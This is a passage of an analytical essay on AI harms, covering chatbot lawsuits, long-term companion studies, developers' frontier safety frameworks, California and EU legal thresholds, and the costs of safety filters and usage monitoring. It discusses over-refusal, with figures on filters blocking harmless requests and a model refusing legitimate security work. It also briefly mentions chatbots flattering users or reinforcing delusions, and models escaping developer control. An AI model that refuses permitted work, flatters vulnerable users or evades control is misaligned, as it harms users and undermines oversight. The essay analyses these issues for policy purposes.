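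The claims in these suits are unproven, and there are far too few suits to estimate how often ChatGPT harms people. But a court can examine one person's conversations, medical history and last weeks, and judge whether the chatbot contributed to what happened, a question that statistics can't settle. The states' central claim is partly about what OpenAI told the public, so the states might win without showing how many users came to harm.

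Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to go uncorrected when nobody can trace the harm to them. A death that follows months of saved conversations is easier to trace than a slight rise in loneliness among millions of people. Lawsuits may therefore push companies to fix the rarest and worst failures first, and do little about the milder ones that affect the most users.

### What would show that harm accumulates

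In the theory of accumulative risk, small effects matter because they persist and build on one another. Trials lasting a few weeks can't test whether they do. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study here, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more at the end. Those who stayed heavily involved had lower well-being and spent less time with other people.

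These results fit a harmful feedback loop, but the links were weak and the study was not an experiment. Almost two thirds of the original group did not return. Zhang and colleagues also measured time with friends and AI use in the same final survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot displaced friends or people turned to it after their friendships faded. Of those who answered again, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, which suggests that many people don't get drawn in more deeply over time.

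A stronger test would follow randomly chosen groups for a year or more, with one group using less AI than the other. It would be hard to run because few people would give up AI for that long. Zhao and colleagues add that as fewer people remain who don't use AI, researchers will find it harder to study what happens when someone starts. Studies of shorter breaks, repeated every year with new participants, could at least show whether the effect of stopping grows as people rely more on AI.

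Researchers also need separate results for different kinds of users. Li and colleagues cite a study of teenagers in which social media use was linked to better mood in some, worse mood in others and neither in the rest. Researchers have begun to report results for subgroups of AI users, such as people who have used ChatGPT for years. They know much less about people with a history of psychosis, who may be at the greatest risk and whom they can't ethically expose to a chatbot that might reinforce delusions.

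Severe harms are too rare for trials of this size to measure. About 0.6% of American adults attempt suicide in a year. A trial would need to follow roughly 550,000 people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.66%. The largest trial described here had about 2,000 people and lasted a month.

Population statistics cover everyone, but they are noisy. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and that total has recently changed by a few hundred to more than a thousand from year to year, so an extra 500 deaths caused by chatbots would not be noticeable in the national figure. Researchers could instead study abrupt changes in access, such as long outages or Italy's block of ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. They could compare hospital admissions for psychosis or suicide attempts in the affected places with those in similar places where people still had access.

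AI companies hold the most useful data, because they can see how each person's conversations change over months. If OpenAI published every quarter the share of its weekly users who show signs of distress, using the same method each time, outsiders could check whether distress was rising faster among users than in the general population. With users' consent, researchers could also link conversations to health records to see whether people the software flags fare better or worse than similar people who don't use a chatbot.

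## How safety teams should divide their effort

Safety teams have to decide what to work on before anyone knows how much loneliness chatbots cause or how likely an engineered epidemic is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made part of that decision in their **frontier safety frameworks**, their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. All three frameworks concentrate on rare, severe events and leave most everyday harm to other teams and policies.

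### What the developers track

Each company picks abilities that could lead to severe harm, tests its models for them, and requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one without human help. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

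The table compares that document with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | threshold | threshold | threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | none | research only | threshold |
| Cyberattacks | none | threshold | threshold |
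| AI that speeds up AI research | threshold | threshold | threshold |
| AI that undermines human control | threshold | research only | lower-level threshold |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | none | removed in 2025 | exploratory threshold |

"Research only" means that OpenAI studies the danger but has set no threshold for it.

The companies also differ on how bad an outcome has to be. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Google DeepMind added a lower tier in April 2026 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm".

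A company can act on a danger that its framework leaves out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that cyberattacks have no threshold in Anthropic's framework but drove more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else. Because of Mythos 5's hacking ability, Anthropic had already limited the model to invited organisations that secure critical software. It released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that block more requests.

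A company can also move a threshold when a model gets close to it. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model in that situation, and that safety experts disagreed about the changes. OpenAI's conditions require it to announce any adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

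Anthropic had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In February 2026, it began separating what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't commit to the second by itself. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking came under the same pressure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after a model called Astra neared that threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, so the revision doesn't break its promise. But a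 rule that a company rewrites as it becomes relevant protects the public less than its wording suggests.

### Why persuasion left one list and joined another

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger until April 2025, when it adopted five tests for the dangers it tracks. Each danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible on that scale or at that cost without advanced AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these tests and that many of the problems it causes need solutions across society. It still bans using its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations.

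Evidence from elections gives that decision some support. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely moved people's opinions, and the influence operations that OpenAI caught in 2024 reached few real people. The last of the five tests is harder to defend as a general rule, because it excludes slow harms that people could still reverse, however large they become. A gradual loss of political influence might eventually count as irremediable, but it would probably fail the measurability test because there is no agreed way to test a model for it. Accumulative risk is missing from OpenAI's list because of how the company built the list, so its absence is weak evidence about the size of the risk.

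Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if its conversations can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company calls it exploratory.

Google DeepMind also reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly than other threats and that societies can defend themselves, so it advises against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. It still tracks the danger, with lighter precautions, whereas OpenAI treated the slowness as a reason to stop tracking it. Google DeepMind's approach seems better when there is little evidence, because a company that keeps testing will notice if the danger grows. Google DeepMind (2026) describes one such test. Researchers measure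 people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a group without AI or to an AI with or without explicit steering, then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. They record both how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries.

OpenAI has since had to address manipulation again because European rules cover it. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it includes harmful manipulation.

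### What counts as a catastrophe in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
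- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only harm from a single incident. If chatbots contributed to 10,000 deaths a year in 10,000 separate conversations, none would count towards the threshold, but a chemical attack that killed 51 people would count if a model had given the attackers expert help. The October 2026 theft from Binance was large enough, but people planned and ran it, so it would probably fall outside the definition too.

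Ten thousand separate deaths could qualify as a "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act, which sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the European market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That harm must also be able to spread at scale.

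Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Chin lists its four named risks as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies also have to look for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health. In choosing which to include, they consider how fast a harm arrives, whether it sets off other harms, and whether anyone could reverse it. Similar properties matter in the argument about accumulative risk.

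The European definition is broader but easier to dispute. A company could argue that a slight rise in loneliness among its users isn't specific to the most capable models, since weaker chatbots might cause it too. California's threshold is harder to dispute in that way, but it excludes harm that happens one person at a time. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's legal document defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If OpenAI applies that in Europe, it is using California's narrow definition for the EU's broad term.

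Neither law has replaced the companies' own definitions. Anthropic says that its policy does not adopt SB 53's wording and that it meets the legal requirements through separate documents. A chemical attack that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe under California law and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Why the larger total need not get the next hour

All of these definitions sort harms by size. Size alone can't tell a team where to put its next employee, because the team needs to know how much harm that employee would prevent:

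> harm averted by one more unit of work = total harm × share of it that the extra unit prevents

How much effort a safety team gives a problem should depend on how preventable the harm is and how many people already work on it. The first people to tackle a problem usually find the easy, effective measures, leaving harder or less effective ones for those who join later.

Suppose AI's everyday harms kill 10,000 people a year and AI adds 6,000 expected deaths a year from engineered epidemics. The first figure is the invented one from the break-even calculation, and the second is the middle estimate from the reviewers of Righetti's model. Suppose also that 1,000 people work on the everyday harms and 100 on the epidemics, and that each doubling of staff cuts the remaining deaths by 10%. The staff numbers and the 10% are also invented.

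| | Everyday harm | Engineered epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| People already working on it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Deaths a year that one more person would avert | 1.5 | 9 |

The next person should work on epidemics, although everyday harm kills more people. Each person moved to epidemics makes moving another less valuable, and on these assumptions moving more people stops being worthwhile once about 350 of the 1,100 work on epidemics.

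The answer also reverses easily. If doubling the staff cut epidemic deaths by only 1.5%, perhaps because attackers would switch to a model with no safeguards, adding one person to that work would avert 1.3 deaths, and that person should work on everyday harm instead. People who disagree about priorities often argue over the first row of the table when they actually disagree about how much the work achieves.

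It also matters who is best placed to act. Only a developer can make its chatbot flatter people less, and a change to the model reaches every user at once. Banks are better placed to stop fraudulent transfers, and companies that sell genetic material are better placed to check who is buying it. An hour of a developer's engineering time may therefore do a lot of good if spent on reducing flattery or refusing dangerous requests, but very little if spent on disease surveillance, even though surveillance might be the best use of a health ministry's money.

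Some work also has a deadline. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, but it can't take the weights back afterwards. A team might sensibly spend a month on that test even if another problem deserves more of its time over the year.

Finally, an hour of research can do more good than an hour spent preventing harm, because nobody knows the real figures for any row of the table. Repeating the laboratory trial of novices using current models, or studying heavy chatbot users for a year, could change the estimates by far more than one employee could change the harm. Such studies are worth doing mainly when the results could change what people do, including how they set budgets.

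### What safeguards cost ordinary users

A filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks harmless ones that look similar. If people send a billion harmless requests a day and the filter blocks 0.1% of them, it blocks a million a day.

If the same billion requests include 1,000 dangerous ones and the filter catches 95% of those, it blocks 950 dangerous requests and a million harmless ones. Fewer than one in a thousand blocked requests is dangerous, so a block is very weak evidence against the person who made the request. Spending two minutes reviewing each blocked request would take more than 4,000 people working eight hours a day, every day.

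The filter can still be worth using. If each wrong refusal wastes five minutes, users lose about 30 million hours a year, or roughly $600 million at $20 an hour. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, and by that standard the filter would justify that loss if it prevented about 47 deaths a year. That is less than 1% of the 6,000 expected deaths from engineered epidemics.

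But some refusals do more than waste five minutes. Someone who asks how to help a child who has swallowed a pesticide may give up after a refusal. If one wrong refusal in 100,000 led to a death, a million a day would cause 3,650 deaths a year, and the filter would have to prevent more than 60% of the epidemic deaths to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured that rate, so the calculation mostly shows how much the result depends on who gets blocked.

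Wrong refusals fall mainly on people whose work resembles dangerous activity, such as toxicologists, virologists and security engineers. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 0.1% of all harmless requests. If 0.5% of harmless requests come from these people and all the wrong refusals fall on them, the filter refuses one in five of their harmless requests. A product with a low average rate of wrong refusals can therefore be much less useful to the people most likely to build defences.

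Astra is a current example. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release refuses advanced security tasks, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw is real. Defenders write these to decide which flaws to fix first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI reserved the strongest features for a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra* adds that ordinary tasks may slow down, pause or stop. OpenAI plans to widen access for defenders, and the delay matters because attackers can use other models in the meantime.

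Screening requests with two models in sequence can reduce wrongful refusals while keeping most of the protection. A 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) has a small, cheap model scan content and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis. If the first model wrongly flags 1% of a billion harmless requests a day and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, 100,000 people a day would be refused, a tenth as many as before. If each model independently catches 95% of dangerous requests, the pair would catch about 90%.

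An accident at Anthropic hints at how rare dangerous requests may be. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, people hired by outside firms to rate its models' answers used those models without the biological filters. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with them. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had, found 62 suspicious ones outside its own security testing, and saw no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

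If that search had covered every exchange, it would have flagged fewer than one in two million. At that rate, a billion requests a day would produce about 500 flags instead of a million. But the search covered only saved transcripts, and paid raters may have little reason to ask about pathogens. The accident is better evidence that a safeguard can fail for almost a year without anyone noticing.

Safeguards also use computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That overhead means higher prices, slower answers or lower usage limits for users, even those the monitoring never interrupts.

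### What each position would pay for

People who put severe misuse first want capability thresholds, tests before release, and limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic recommends that once a model could help people with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon, its developer should have to make a strong case that individuals and small teams aren't significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. In practice, that means filters that are hard to bypass, checks on users who want exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model.

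The value of work on misuse safeguards depends heavily on what other companies do. Google DeepMind warns that some of its safeguards will protect society only if every relevant developer adopts similar ones. If an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, adding an engineer to one company's filter may prevent almost no harm. That engineer might achieve more by helping to write a standard for all companies. But a filter can still stop attackers who are careless or don't know which other models are good enough.

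People worried about accumulative risk want long-term studies of how using AI changes users. Li and colleagues argue that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a product's replies doesn't show that the product is safe for sustained use. They want evaluators to follow changes over many conversations and add safeguards only against mechanisms of harm that the evidence supports.

A developer could run these studies far more cheaply than anyone else. Companies often release an update to some users before others, and if they chose the first group at random, each release would also be an experiment. A trial needs about 550,000 people to detect a 10% rise in suicide attempts. No university could recruit that many, but they would make up only about 0.06% of the users of a product with a billion users. The obstacles are getting users' consent and linking their data to health records. A company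 would also have to stop the experiment if one group began to do worse, and it might be reluctant to publish the result.

The third set of recommendations comes from people who see AI as a normal technology and centres on public investment in resilience. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences, of which making models behave well is only one. Much of this work happens outside the model, in hospital networks, laboratory order desks and the public health system.

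Private companies tend to underfund resilience measures. A developer that funded a disease surveillance network would bear the whole cost, while its rivals and everyone else shared the benefit. This is a reason to expect large gains from more public money, and to doubt that developers will fund these measures themselves. "Resilience" can also be a vague label for any spending that sounds useful, so a ministry should have to say which harm a measure reduces and by how much, as a company should for a filter.

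These three recommendations compete less than you might expect from the argument between their supporters, because different people would carry them out. For example, a virologist who tests models for a developer wouldn't be the person installing software updates in a hospital. The recommendations do compete when they draw on the same resource, such as a developer's computing power or a government's fund for AI safety research.

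### Monitoring that serves more than one purpose

Monitoring how people use AI is the clearest example of a measure that helps with several kinds of harm at once. It can detect rising distress among heavy users, a fraud spread over thousands of chats, or someone gradually assembling the parts of an attack. But it also gives a company a record of people's medical worries, quarrels and politics.

A company can track everyday harms without knowing who said what. An automated system can summarise each conversation, remove names and other identifying details, group similar summaries, and show staff only the groups that cover many people. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, works roughly this way. Without reading anyone's messages, staff might learn that questions about self-harm rose by a tenth in a month.

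The same protection hides a lone attacker, because one person never reaches the minimum group size. A team guarding against an engineered epidemic needs to find exactly that person. To catch attackers, a company has to keep individual records for a time and let staff open the few that a filter flags. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because an attack can consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. It also reports finding accounts that intruders had stolen and used against the customers who owned them, and it caught some of these only by comparing many requests.

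Customers who paid for a service that keeps no data lose something they valued, and, according to ai.rud.is, some heavily regulated ones may leave. Thirty days is also too short to cover a weapons project, which can take years, or the effects of a companion chatbot, which may take as long to appear. A sensible division would be grouped statistics for everyone, short-lived records that staff open only after a flag, and longer records for volunteers in a study. Outside auditors could check that staff follow the rules.

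Other measures also serve more than one aim. Faster software updates protect a hospital from criminals whether or not they use AI. Randomized trials of manipulation, like Google DeepMind's, could show whether a model flatters lonely users as well as whether it could sway voters. Reports of serious incidents would help researchers estimate the harm from both everyday use and misuse, provided that companies reported a death after months of conversation with a model as readily as a theft committed with one. A team will undervalue these measures if it counts only the benefits to its own problem.

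### Complaints from both sides

Critics of the frameworks say that developers neglect the harms people already suffer. Li and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't assume bad faith. A manager can make a team responsible for dangerous answers, but slow changes in how users think may not be anyone's responsibility.

The companies reply that the frameworks are only part of their safety work. OpenAI says it addresses many risks below its bar for severe harm, and Anthropic points to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers, both from October 2026. Critics mostly don't deny that this work exists. Their stronger point is that crossing a threshold for biology can hold up a model's release, but there is no such threshold for loneliness or flattery.

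The opposite complaint is that attention to present harms takes effort away from preventing catastrophe. OpenAI set its bar high so that the most severe risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic likewise wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most rather than cover every legal obligation. A framework that listed forty harms might leave readers unsure which ones could stop a release.

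The concern that work on everyday harms will draw effort away from rare dangers has some merit, since outside pressure already favours visible harms. Nine American states are suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT said to its users, and no state can sue over an epidemic that hasn't happened. A company that follows its lawyers' advice could gradually neglect rare dangers without ever deciding to. But the two kinds of work need different people. A clinician who improves replies to suicidal users would not otherwise be testing a model's knowledge of virology. The concern is stronger for computing power, senior managers' time and new posts that could go to either kind of specialist.

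Evidence on staffing could show which complaint is closer to the truth, but little of it is public, and the best-known report is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Even an undisputed reorganisation would be hard to interpret, because a company that spreads specialists across its product teams can end up doing more safety work or less.

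Developers could settle much of this question by publishing, each year, how many people and how much computing power they devote to addressing severe misuse, loss of control and harms to ordinary users. They could also publish how often their filters refuse harmless requests, with separate figures for medicine, biology and security. Outsiders could then compare how much an extra hour of work would likely achieve in each area, instead of guessing from the length of a policy document.
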